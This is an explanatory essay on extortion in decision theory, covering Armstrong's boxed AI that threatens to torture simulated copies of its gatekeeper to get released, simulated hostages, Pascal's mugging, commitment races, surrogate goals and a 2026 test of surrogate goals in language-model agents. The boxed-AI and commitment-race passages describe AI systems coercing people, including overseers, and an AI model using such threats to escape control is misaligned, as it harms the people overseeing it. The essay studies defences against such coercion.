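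Like a bluff, the defence is also weaker if Dave doubts that it will be carried out. Suppose he believes the AI but thinks there is only a one in ten chance that anybody will ever run the defensive simulations. By INDIFFERENCE, nine tenths of his credence goes to worlds in which nearly every reader of the message is one of the AI's copies. The reward would then have to be nine times as good as the torture is bad, however many galaxies he means to use. He has good reason for doubt, because the plan depends on his spending vast resources to keep a promise to himself after the danger has passed, a problem that Schelling's threatener also faces in carrying out his threats.

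A more modest proposal was to save the AI's memory before shutting it down. In a few years, with better computers, people could recover the copies and give them enough good years to make up for what they had suffered. The drawback is that people would have to keep a record of a dangerous AI.

### A rule without a derivation

Yudkowsky also gave a more general answer to Armstrong's problem. He thought it obvious that one should ignore all blackmail threats and respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade. But he wasn't sure how to derive this rule, because it relied on parts of timeless and updateless decision theory, two forerunners of FDT, that nobody had worked out yet. Someone else recalled a note once on a whiteboard "at the house" that read "The Singularity Institute does NOT negotiate with counterfactual terrorists". The Singularity Institute is now called the Machine Intelligence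 Research Institute.

The admission shows that in 2010 the slogan was closer to a conjecture than a settled policy, despite its confident wording. One commenter asked how the rule applies to an AI that makes the threat because it wrongly predicted that the gatekeeper would give in. Others replied only that the gatekeeper should ignore the threat or retaliate out of spite. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky was still waiting in July 2010 for a version of timeless decision theory in which the rule could be formally proved.

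*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a later argument of his for the same rule. He argued that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock, because if it is doing worse it can behave like one. The exception is when it meets someone willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. In his view, an agent gains from being able to respond to good offers but not to threats.

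The fact that the boxed AI would gain nothing by threatening a rock protects Dave only if the AI treats him as it would treat a rock. The AI may have to simulate Dave to find out whether he will open the box, which it doesn't need to do with a rock.

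## Simulated people held as hostages

In a short story posted on LessWrong in 2011, 2,376 aliens, each a soft black sphere two inches across, demand the death of everyone on Earth. Some years earlier, a few people had copied their brains into a computer and posted the data on the internet. The aliens picked up the data with radio telescopes and made a trillion copies of these people. They will torture the copies until the humans march into death camps. They have sent videos and engineering diagrams, and human analysts have confirmed that the threat is real.

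Fred, who works for General Thud, wants to surrender, because ten billion deaths would be less bad than a trillion people in torment. Thud fires him and goes back to sleep. Nobody has scanned either man, so neither has to worry, as Dr. Evil did, that he might be in danger himself. The aliens have leverage over Fred only because he cares about the people in the spheres, and they have none over Thud because he doesn't.

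In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a similar possibility, "mind crime", in which an AI mistreats morally important minds inside its own computations. For example, it might simulate people to study human psychology and then destroy them. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary written for an online reading group, lists blackmail as another reason for creating such minds. One participant doubted that mind crime belonged among the chapter's catastrophic failures, since it wouldn't stop actual humans from doing anything, though it could if the AI used the simulated minds to blackmail them.

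### What Fred has to believe

The story settles several questions that a real target would have to answer for himself. Let *N* be the number of simulated victims, *c* Fred's credence that they are conscious, and *w* the weight he gives a conscious simulated person relative to a citizen. Let *t* be how many times worse than death he thinks the torture is, and *D* the number of citizens who would die if he surrendered. As before, *p* is the chance that the victims suffer if he refuses, and *q* the chance that they suffer anyway if he complies. If he simply adds up harms, he should surrender when

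(*p* − *q*) × *c* × *w* × *t* × *N* > *D*.

There are a hundred victims for every citizen. Even if the torture is no worse than death, Fred should surrender if *c* × *w* is above 0.01, provided the aliens are sure to keep their word. Someone who thought there was a one in five chance that the simulations were conscious, and counted a conscious one as a tenth of a citizen, would be over the threshold. (Someone who thinks it wrong to kill innocent people to spare others would refuse whatever the numbers.)

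The aliens can overcome more scepticism by making more copies. Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software is quick and easy to copy exactly if there is hardware to run it, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. An ordinary kidnapper, by contrast, has to catch and guard every hostage. But it isn't obvious that a trillion exact copies matter a trillion times as much as one. If all the copies of a person go through exactly the same torture, someone might hold that there is only one experience, which the aliens are running in many places, and so they have only a handful of hostages.

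Fred also needs to expect that surrender will help the victims. Readers of the story asked why the aliens would stop the torture once everybody was dead, and whether they might just delete the victims. The diagrams show what the spheres are computing now, but once everybody has died in the death camps, nobody will be left to check what the spheres compute next. If Fred thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the torture would continue even if he surrendered, the threshold for *c* × *w* rises to 0.1, and the sceptic in the last example should refuse.

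### Naming a bigger number

Most threateners couldn't supply engineering diagrams, and in 2007 Yudkowsky described one who offers no evidence at all. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill a number of people far too large to write out in ordinary digits. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if he names only 10<sup>30</sup> people and there is a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance that he is telling the truth, the expected number of deaths is ten billion. If the target is more doubtful, the stranger can name a larger number.

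Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a good reason to believe in God. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him larger and larger rewards. The problem also arises with promises, so a policy of refusing threats wouldn't remove it.

The main reply is that a claim should become less credible as the number in it grows. Suppose a target thinks a threat against a thousand simulated people has a one in a million chance of being real. If her credence falls tenfold each time the number rises tenfold, she will think a threat against 10<sup>12</sup> people has a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance. The expected number of victims is 0.001 in both cases, so the threatener gains nothing by exaggerating. If her credence falls faster, he does worse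 by exaggerating.

It is harder to explain why her credence should fall so fast. On one common approach, a hypothesis is more probable if it takes less information to state. A number like Yudkowsky's can be stated in a few symbols, so its size need not make the threat much less probable. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the fall. If that many people exist, hardly any of them can decide the fate of all the others, so the target should think it correspondingly unlikely that she can. Yudkowsky later objected that this makes her almost impossible to convince. If the threat concerned 10<sup>100</sup> people, she would have to keep disbelieving it even after the stranger tore a hole in the sky to prove his powers, unless she thought that sight was about 10<sup>100</sup> times as likely if he was telling the truth as if he was not.

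The target can also ask whether her five dollars would make any difference. In Fred's formula, *N* is multiplied by *p* − *q*, and a being who can kill that many people may be just as likely to do it after she pays. If *p* and *q* are equal, the size of *N* doesn't matter. But if paying lowers the chance of the killings even slightly, a large enough *N* makes paying worthwhile.

None of this helps Fred, who knows how many victims there are and has good evidence that the threat is real.

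### Caring less or refusing

After losing his job, Fred has nightmares about the people in the spheres and sees an analyst named Michael. Michael gets him to admit that he didn't care about simulations as a teenager and that Thud's indifference is not inconsistent. Fred's concern gives the aliens influence over him, and Michael offers him a procedure to change his preferences.

One reader concluded from the story that it is crazy to care about other minds merely because they exist and have experiences like ours. Another asked why caring should be blamed, since Fred surrenders only because he also follows a decision rule that gives in to extortion.

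Becoming indifferent is worthwhile by Fred's present values only if it reduces the torture. It might, if the aliens found out and concluded that torturing simulations was pointless. But they could suspect that he hadn't really changed, and if they lose nothing by trying, a slight chance that torture would sway him is reason enough to try it. Fred would then feel better, but the people in the spheres would suffer as before. If he only wanted his future preferences to be satisfied, he could go further and learn to like the universe exactly as it is.

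If Fred refuses to surrender but still cares about the simulated people, the aliens have the same reason to leave him alone, because they gain nothing by threatening someone who won't surrender, whatever his motives. The two defences would make him act differently in other situations. Suppose a laboratory on Earth is mistreating simulated people through carelessness, and Fred could stop it with a phone call. He would make the call if he still cared about them, but not if he had followed Michael's procedure. If he still cared, he might also try to rescue the hostages or go to war with the aliens. Some readers favoured war, partly because it would protect whichever planet the aliens threatened next.

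*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that changes how it responds to blackmail while still caring about what is threatened. The AI at first cares only about paperclips and later comes to care about people too. Worried that somebody will threaten to kill many people or destroy many paperclips, it rewrites its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, so that giving in to blackmail counts as an enormous loss. It does this in a way that convinces potential blackmailers. Like Schwarz's proud man, it can now refuse without a new decision theory. It could also have protected itself by ceasing to care about people and paperclips, but that would have defeated the purpose, judged by the values it had when it made the choice.

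Miller and colleagues think an agent will usually want to change its utility function only if three conditions hold. It must expect the change to serve its old values better, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. The last condition is a problem for Fred, because the aliens picked up other people's brain data but not his, so they can't observe his utility function.

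If the aliens will carry out the torture whatever his policy is, refusing leaves a trillion people in torment, and a Fred who still cares will mind that very much. One reader thought that the puzzle had no definite answer for this reason. The story doesn't reveal whether the aliens would have been less likely to issue the ultimatum to people who refuse. If it would have made no difference, and Fred's arithmetic is right, he should surrender. (He should also look for a third option.)

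### Are narrow goals safer?

Thud's immunity suggests that an agent with narrow goals is harder to extort. An agent that cares only about its own planet can pressure one that cares about every mind that can suffer by creating minds and hurting them, but the second agent can't pressure the first this way. One reader gave the example of an agent that hates any heap with a non-prime number of pebbles. Aliens could extort it by building such heaps on their home planet and sending pictures. By this reasoning, it is more foolish to care about things that are farther away.

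But the AI in Miller and colleagues' story started with about as narrow a goal as an agent can have, and anyone who could destroy paperclips could have threatened it. An agent is exposed if others can easily damage something it values, however few things it values. Another reader proposed a variant in which the aliens abduct nine tenths of humanity and demand that the rest kill themselves, and in that case Thud would lose his immunity. The argument for narrow goals also counts against caring about strangers in a distant country, and in the end against caring about anything. An agent that cared about nothing couldn't be extorted, but few people would want to be like that. If an agent refuses extortion and others can predict this, its broad concern doesn't give them a way to extort it, though it still has more to lose to someone who carries out threats regardless.

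Most people may already be safe from such threats. One sceptic imagined somebody telling the president of the United States that 10<sup>50</sup> simulated beings would suffer for a billion years each unless he obeyed. The president would think the speaker was crazy and ignore the threat. Threatening an identifiable American would be far more effective. A philosopher who cares about simulations also cares about her family, career and safety, and anybody willing to torture simulations would presumably be willing to threaten those. This is a plausible guess about how people would react, not an experimental result.

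It carries less weight when the threatener has no other way to hurt the target. Thud destroys one of the aliens by squeezing it, and Armstrong's boxed AI can only compute and send text. Simulated hostages suit a threatener with a lot of computing power and little other power. The target might also be an AI that cares a lot about digital minds and has no family or career to threaten.

### A torturer who offers to stop

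Anyone who wants to refuse extortion has to be able to recognise it. Suppose an AI has created a billion beings and is torturing them, and it offers to stop permanently if paid. The target can pay or refuse, whatever the AI's motive. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's rule about ignoring blackmail and accepting beneficial trades, someone argued that the right response depends on why the torture began. If the AI began it to extract the payment, the target should refuse. If the AI tortures because it enjoys doing so, stopping is a real sacrifice, and a payment could leave both sides better off.

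Suppose, with invented numbers, that paying costs the target 20 and the torture is as bad for her as losing 50. If she always refuses, she loses 50 to an AI that enjoys torture, and nothing to an AI that tortures only for money and can predict her. If she always pays, she loses 20 to either kind. If she can't tell them apart, paying is the better policy when more than two fifths of the AIs she might deal with enjoy torture.

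An extortionist AI therefore has a reason to pretend that it enjoys torture. It could even rewrite itself to be sadistic, so that its threats became offers. Someone in the discussion replied that the target would have to consider the AI's whole past, including any decision, even a billion years ago, to become sadistic in order to blackmail more effectively.

A policy of refusing threats can also rule out hard bargains. Schelling's house buyer, who bets that he will pay no more than $16,000, commits himself to rejecting higher prices he would otherwise have accepted. This is a threat by Schelling's definition. A seller who would be content with $16,000 loses a good sale if she refuses all such threats. Most people would call the buyer tough rather than an extortionist, since the seller would have had no sale if he had never turned up. An AI that assigns an enormous loss to yielding to blackmail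 must distinguish blackmail from hard bargaining, or it will turn down ordinary business.

### Worse than what?

*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, another LessWrong post, uses a default to distinguish blackmail from trade. A blackmailer leaves his victim with two options that are both worse for her than the default, one of which is better for him. A trader offers her something better than the default. Without a default, she couldn't tell refraining from harm apart from doing good, and could count somebody not blowing up her car as a gift, but it is difficult to say what the default is.

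The baseline could be how things stood beforehand. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on the ethics of AI systems, follows the philosopher Robert Nozick in treating coercion as a threat to make someone worse off than she was before. But if an AI begins the torture before it contacts the target, it can claim to be offering an improvement. This baseline also gives an odd result if a man finds a child drowning in a pond and won't pull her out for less than $1,000. He is offering to improve the situation he found, but he seems to be an extortionist.

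*Beneficent Intelligence* adds the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's condition that the coercer has no right to impose the restriction. This suggests judging a proposal against a moral baseline, which is what the other party ought to do. The man ought to save the child without payment, so demanding something in return is extortion. But an AI that tortures for pleasure also ought to stop without being given anything. If the target refuses its offer on those grounds, the torture continues and her refusal deters nobody.

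People also disagree about what others ought to do. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public. *Semi-open thread: blackmail* describes a contract to build a car for £100 that doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs £1, green paint costs £150, and the buyer much prefers black. Suppose the builder threatens to paint the car green unless the buyer pays another £50. The contract doesn't forbid green, but his only reason to use it would be to pressure the buyer.

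Ordinary blackmail raises a similar puzzle, because a blackmailer often threatens something he seems to be entitled to do, such as revealing a true secret. *Blackmail, Subjectivity and Culpability* discusses the answer that whenever blackmail is wrongful, the threatened act is itself impermissible. The act might be impermissible because the blackmailer intends it to hurt the victim, but philosophers dispute whether an intention can make an act impermissible.

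One commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggested asking what the other party would do if he thought the target didn't respond to incentives. This test fits the purpose of a refusal policy better than a moral test does. The AI that enjoys torture would carry on, so it is making an offer, while the AI that wants money wouldn't have started. The test also distinguishes a man who likes his music loud and wants ten dollars to turn it down from a man who turned it up to collect the ten dollars. The second man's neighbour would be better off if the man had never been able to propose the deal.

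Some deals combine a trade with a threat. According to another commenter, nineteenth-century railway companies put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages to encourage people to buy second-class tickets. A passenger gains from being able to take the train, but loses because the company expects her to pay to avoid the bench.

This baseline is incomplete because nobody has specified what an agent that doesn't respond to incentives would do. The test also implies that if a man who loves blowing up cars asks for $10,000 to leave yours alone, he is making an offer rather than a threat, although you would probably call it extortion.

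*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggests that blackmail may not be a distinct kind of decision problem. The word may describe how it feels when your mind has concluded, by a process you can't inspect, that you shouldn't cooperate. In that case, anyone following the advice never to give in to blackmail must rely mostly on intuition to tell which demands count. A target could try to decide explicitly instead, by asking what each policy would encourage. Paying blackmailers gives them more reason to dig up her secrets, just as paying merchants gives them more reason to stock what she wants. She wants to attract merchants and deter blackmailers. But this approach requires her to predict how others will respond to her, which a simple rule against blackmail was supposed to make unnecessary.

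An automated system that responds to threats also needs a way to identify them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a prompt for using a language model to detect threats against a surrogate goal, a harmless outcome meant to draw threats away from what matters. The prompt defines a coercive threat as one agent intimidating another to gain something. It excludes natural hazards such as earthquakes but gives no baseline, so the model would have to decide on its own whether Schelling's house buyer was intimidating the seller.

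## Threateners who commit first

A target who has settled on refusing is safe from a threatener who finds out what she would do before deciding whether to threaten her. But a threatener can instead commit to threatening everyone and carrying out the threat after every refusal. If he does this before she has settled on refusing, and she knows it, she is better off giving in. This is the strongest objection to deciding in advance to refuse, because the threatener is also committing in advance.

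The following game, which is not from any of the papers, shows how the two commitments compete. Its stakes, in millions of dollars, come from Counterfactual Blackmail. The target's policy is either to pay or to refuse. The threatener either predicts every target perfectly and threatens only those who would pay (selective), or threatens everyone (indiscriminate). The table lists the target's payoff first.

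| | Selective threatener | Indiscriminate threatener |
|---|---|---|
| **Target pays** | −100, 100 | −100, 100 |
| **Target refuses** | 0, 0 | −150, −150 |

An equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither side can improve on by changing its own policy alone. This game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In the first, the target refuses and the threatener is selective. She would lose 100 by switching to paying, and he would lose 150 by switching to threatening everyone. In the second, she pays and he threatens everyone. She would lose another 50 by refusing, and he would gain nothing by becoming selective.

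Each side therefore wants the other to see it commit first. If the threatener learns that she has bound herself to refuse, he does best to be selective, and she loses nothing. If she learns that he has bound himself to threaten everyone, she does best to pay him 100. If each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, they both lose 150.

The threatener's commitment has a weakness, though, because threatening only the targets who will give in never earns him less than threatening everyone, and it saves him 150 whenever a target would refuse. So he has a reason to threaten everyone only if doing so will change what targets do.

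### When some threateners threaten everyone

A target may have to choose her policy without knowing which kind of threatener she will meet. Suppose a share *q* of threateners are indiscriminate and the rest are selective. If she pays, she loses 100 to either kind. If she refuses, she loses nothing to a selective threatener and 150 to an indiscriminate one, so her average loss is 150*q*. Refusing is the better policy when

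150*q* < 100,

which means that *q* has to be below two thirds. If the selective threateners' predictions are only 90 per cent accurate, the threshold falls to 0.6, because some of them will threaten her by mistake.

A small demand weakens the case for refusing, as it does when predictions are inaccurate. With perfect prediction, the threshold for *q* is the demand divided by the harm, so it would be only 1 per cent if the threateners asked for $1.5 million.

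The share *q* also depends on what targets do. An indiscriminate threatener makes money only if more than 60 per cent of all targets pay, for the same reason that the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail had to be more than 60 per cent sure of payment. If most targets refuse, the threatener will lose money until he gives up or runs out. But if he has committed himself so firmly that he can't give up, his victims will go on suffering until his money runs out.

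### The race to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) described what can happen when both sides understand the advantage of going first. He focused on agents he called consequentialists, who choose actions entirely for their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. He called them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless enough of their reputation is at stake. A consequentialist won't hand over his lunch money if that will bring the schoolyard bully back every day, but he will if the stakes are high enough or nobody else will hear about it.

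Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control whoever commits later. Who counts as first depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on clock time. An agent that has worked out what another will commit to is already too late to commit first, even if the other hasn't committed yet.

The race is dangerous because it rewards agents for committing before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each resolve to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are mathematical rules for dividing a gain, but they sometimes give different results. Years later the AIs meet, each makes a demand that the other counts as bullying, and they go to war. Neither set out to exploit anyone, so a commitment to resist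 threats can cause a disaster if the two sides disagree about what counts as a threat.

Kokotajlo argued that even an intelligent agent may commit before it is wise enough to foresee the result and make a better commitment. Agents would collectively gain by learning more before they commit, but each of them gains by committing a little sooner than the others. He answered the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among humans by saying that people can't commit themselves as firmly as a program that can alter its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't bind herself to do it.

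Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem. A later proposal would impose a delay before any commitment became binding, so that each side could see what the other had done and withdraw. Its author acknowledged that the delay would create new races.

### Why look?

A commitment can't influence a target who doesn't know about it. In the discussion of Armstrong's boxed AI, someone asked why a person or an AI would bother to verify an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't make one. If the AI offers Dave a proof that it will carry out its threat, he can decline to read it.

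Somebody answered that the AI might already have committed to carrying out the threat against anyone who refuses to inspect its code. The questioner replied that this doesn't solve the puzzle. Dave would inspect the code if he believed the AI had made that commitment, but the questioner asked why he should believe this rather than the opposite before he has looked.

Suppose that one threatener in ten in the game above is indiscriminate. A target who refuses everyone without checking loses 15 on average. If she inspects each threatener and pays only the indiscriminate ones, she loses 10 on average, so checking seems to save her 5. But a selective threatener now gets nothing from her and would get 100 by becoming indiscriminate. If the threateners can see how she decides, they will all commit to being indiscriminate, and she will lose 100. Information doesn't normally hurt a decision maker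 who is free to ignore it, but it hurts her here because the threateners know she will act on it.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post made a similar point about Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver can win by throwing out his steering wheel, but only if the other can see him do it. If he knows the other driver is blindfolded, he has no reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that the drivers could still crash if each misjudged what the other would do.

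An agent that protects itself by avoiding information must also do so early because, as Schelling said of being out of town when the messenger arrives, ignorance is no protection once the threatener has committed himself. An agent that predicts other agents to deal with them may learn of their commitments whether it wants to or not. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) should not simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still made the much weaker claim that the scheme might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

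Kokotajlo has suggested that an AI should avoid thinking in detail about what exploitative agents might commit to until it has found a good way of bargaining, which is similar to the blindfold. This could work for an agent that can control what it thinks about, but it doesn't help a person who has just opened the letter.

### Refusing to respond

Even a target who knows about the commitment can ignore it. Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems to have committed. He gave the example of the Ultimatum Game, in which two players get $10 if they agree how to split it and nothing if they don't. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair. If somebody demands $6, he will agree with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, however early he committed to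 demanding $6, so he would have done better to ask for $5.

The same idea can be applied to the blackmail game, though this calculation isn't Yudkowsky's. Suppose the target pays an indiscriminate threatener 59 per cent of the time, at random. He gains 100 when she pays and loses 150 when she refuses, so he loses 2.5 on average. If he threatens her anyway, she loses 120.5 on average, compared with 150 if she always refused. She needs to know his costs fairly accurately, though, because if a refusal costs him only 50, he gains 38.5 on average. He also mustn't be able to predict her random choice. If she is a program whose random numbers come from her own code, a copy of her will make the same choice, and he can choose to threaten her only when the copy pays.

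Kokotajlo agreed that an agent worthy of being called rational would probably handle these cases well. He worried that somebody might build an AI that follows one of the standard theories, which tell an agent to make the best response to whatever it faces. Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he was only describing properties a solution should have.

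Another commenter argued that the other player could use Yudkowsky's own method against him. Suppose the other player thinks that $9 for himself is fair and punishes people more the further their idea of fairness is from his. Someone who wanted to do as well as possible against him would adopt his idea. Each player then tries to shape the other's incentives while refusing to let the other shape his own. Yudkowsky answered that he would turn such a player down, and that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't reward each other for trying to be one step cleverer. The commenter didn't see why most superintelligent agents would share that attitude, and pointed out that Yudkowsky would lose his dollar too.

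The philosopher Derek Parfit described a contest of this kind in 1984. Two people who can't deceive each other share a desert island, and one has a bomb that would kill them both. He turns himself into someone who always carries out his threats, which lets him make the other man his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This works even though the threatener committed first, because he hadn't thought to threaten to set off the bomb if the slave changed in this way.

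A more careful threatener would have anticipated a commitment to refuse. One reader of Armstrong's post, discussing plans like Yudkowsky's to reset any AI that threatens him, concluded that anyone who might ever want to blackmail somebody should immediately and publicly commit to ignoring other people's commitments to refuse. By the same reasoning, anyone who might be blackmailed should already have committed to ignoring the blackmailer's commitment.

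At the end of Parfit's story, the threatener forgets that the other man has changed, and threatens to blow up the island unless the man gives him a coconut. The man refuses, and they both die. Parfit thought that it had been rational for the man to become someone who ignores threats, but that it was irrational to ignore this one. Burgess and Joyce's view that the rational choice can change over time implies the same.

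In a later exchange, Kokotajlo distinguished exploiting a target from harming it. Nobody can profit by threatening an agent that never gives in, but a threatener who has already committed may still harm it. Another participant pointed out that he need not be stupid to do so, since he may have committed when it looked profitable and now be unable to back out. The refusal policy removes his profit but not the victim's loss, so a way to reduce that loss would be useful.

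### Redirecting the threat

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes giving an agent an extra goal, so that threats target that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. In his example, Alice cares about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Ideally, Bob will now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes a sphere and she stays alive. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in 2016, Baumann named and published it the following year, and Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

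Baumann admits that people can't easily change their values like this, so he mainly has AI systems in mind. (He wonders whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might work as surrogate goals for people, though nobody adopted them for that purpose.)

Suppose the agent in the blackmail game works for an owner, who makes it treat seeing the threatener burn $150 million of his own money as exactly as bad as losing $150 million of hers. The threatener can now threaten to burn his money, which would cost him as much as carrying out the original threat. The table shows what the owner and the threatener actually get if he makes the new threat.

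| | Selective threatener | Indiscriminate threatener |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays** | −100, 100 | −100, 100 |
| **Agent refuses** | 0, 0 | 0, −150 |

The only change is that the owner loses nothing when the agent refuses an indiscriminate threatener. The threatener has no reason to object, because his payoffs are the same in all four cells and the agent is just as likely to pay. If the owner had instead made the agent refuse every threat, she could have cost the threatener $100 million, and he would have had a reason to commit before she did.

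A surrogate goal could also protect copies. An agent that cares about simulated people could come to object to a threatener running a pointless calculation as much as to his torturing simulations with the same computing power. A threatener who would otherwise have tortured a trillion simulations could then run the calculation instead. If he copies the agent after it adopts this goal, the copies will share it.

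### When the threatener has no reason to object

The threatener will target the surrogate goal only if he believes the agent really has it. He might suspect that the owner has told her agent to pretend, since the last table shows that she would lose nothing if it ignored his threat to burn money. He would then threaten what she really cares about. Once an agent has a surrogate goal, it also has a reason to hide it, because revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. He also points out that a threatener who can run an accurate simulation of the agent can check its values for himself, so the copy he uses to predict the agent would also let him confirm that its surrogate goal is real.

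The surrogate must also be as attractive to threaten as the original goal. If it is less attractive, the threatener will ignore it or, worse, punish the agent for adopting it by attacking the original goal. If it is more attractive, the agent will get more threats. Baumann wants the change to be "threatener-neutral" but admits that this is hard to achieve. For example, the price of platinum could fall, which would make it cheaper to threaten to make the sphere.

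Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) examines the further difficulty that only the threatener may know how much he would lose by carrying out each threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one threatener would lose 100 by carrying out the original threat and another would lose 200, because the second has more reputation at stake. The owner can't tell them apart, so she picks a surrogate for which either would lose 150 by carrying out the threat. The first threatener sticks to the original threat because he would lose less by carrying it out. The second switches to the surrogate and is now more willing to make threats than before. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* also treats private information as a key obstacle.

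Finally, the surrogate shouldn't interfere with anything else the agent does, or be easy to combine with a threat to the original goal. Bob might threaten to kill Alice *and* make the sphere. Baumann suggests she should care about the size of the sphere, so that if Bob wants to raise the stakes he can make a bigger one. She could also care only about spheres that somebody makes in order to threaten her, but then she would have to recognise when she is being threatened.

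Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would have a reason to change its values again. Because it now cares about the sphere, it might adopt another surrogate goal to protect itself from threats about the sphere. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to making no more changes. An agent that chooses whole policies wouldn't need to change its values, because it could adopt the policy of responding to threats about the sphere as if it cared.

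### Keeping the contest and removing the harm

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a term from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before, without anyone having to predict how the game would have gone. In the paper's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send its army to claim the desert. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

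| | Bobbesia claims | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland claims** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries claim the desert, there is a devastating war. They can avoid it by agreeing to raise no armies and to send only their leaders if they claim the desert. They also tell their commissions to treat a clash between the leaders as worth −3 to each country, though it is really worth 1. The commissions then face a game with the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices, but nobody dies if the leaders clash.

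Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a symmetric equilibrium in which each side claims the desert a quarter of the time. By their figures, the countries would then clash one time in sixteen, and making the clash harmless would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries only need to assume that their commissions avoid options that are worse whatever the other side does and play games with the same structure in the same way. They don't need to know how often they would clash. Each country must also make its instructions depend on the other's, or one could send its army against an undefended neighbour.

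The paper also defines a unilateral version, in which only one player changes its representative's instructions. This is closer to extortion, where the target can't count on the threatener's help. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that the other side can check afterwards by watching what happens, such as a promise never to use certain actions. Such promises could help where the players can't read each other's programs.

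An improvement that leaves everyone better off may still fail if one side expects the other to take advantage of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wants to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, discusses this problem in a research agenda from April 2026. An owner who knows that a refusal can't hurt her may make her agent refuse more often, much as someone with insurance may take more risks. The threatener would then be worse off and would have a reason to ignore the surrogate. A condition called participation independence might reassure him. It requires the agent to bargain exactly as it would have if he hadn't gone along with the change, so in the blackmail game the agent would have to be as willing to pay as it was before.

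So it matters when the agent adopts the surrogate. If it already has the surrogate goal when it decides how to respond to threats, it will really mind them when it decides. But if the owner decides for it after arranging her own protection, she has nothing to lose by being stubborn. The agenda therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if they come before any other bargaining commitments. Baumann also recommends adopting one before considering measures such as a commitment to refuse, so that any punishment for those measures falls on the surrogate. But a threatener who expects the agent to commit to refusal next has little reason to accept the surrogate, so an owner may not be able to have both a working surrogate and a commitment to refuse.

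Safe Pareto improvements don't entirely remove the race to commit first. The agenda warns that two sides might insist on different improvements, or that one side might rule them out by committing too early to something cruder.

### Trying it with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026, tests whether an agent built on a language model can respond to a surrogate threat just as it would to an ordinary one. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about his restaurant in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version.

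They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. In the second, they fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples of the responses they wanted. The third used three calls to a model. The first call checked whether the message contained a surrogate threat, the second rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and the third responded to the rewritten version. The fourth method was the same, except that they fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

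The model that responds in the last step is told nothing about surrogate goals. If it were told that the threat was only to burn money, it might be less likely to give in, since nobody would get hurt. Like Dr. Evil's duplicate, it has to decide without being able to tell which situation it is in.

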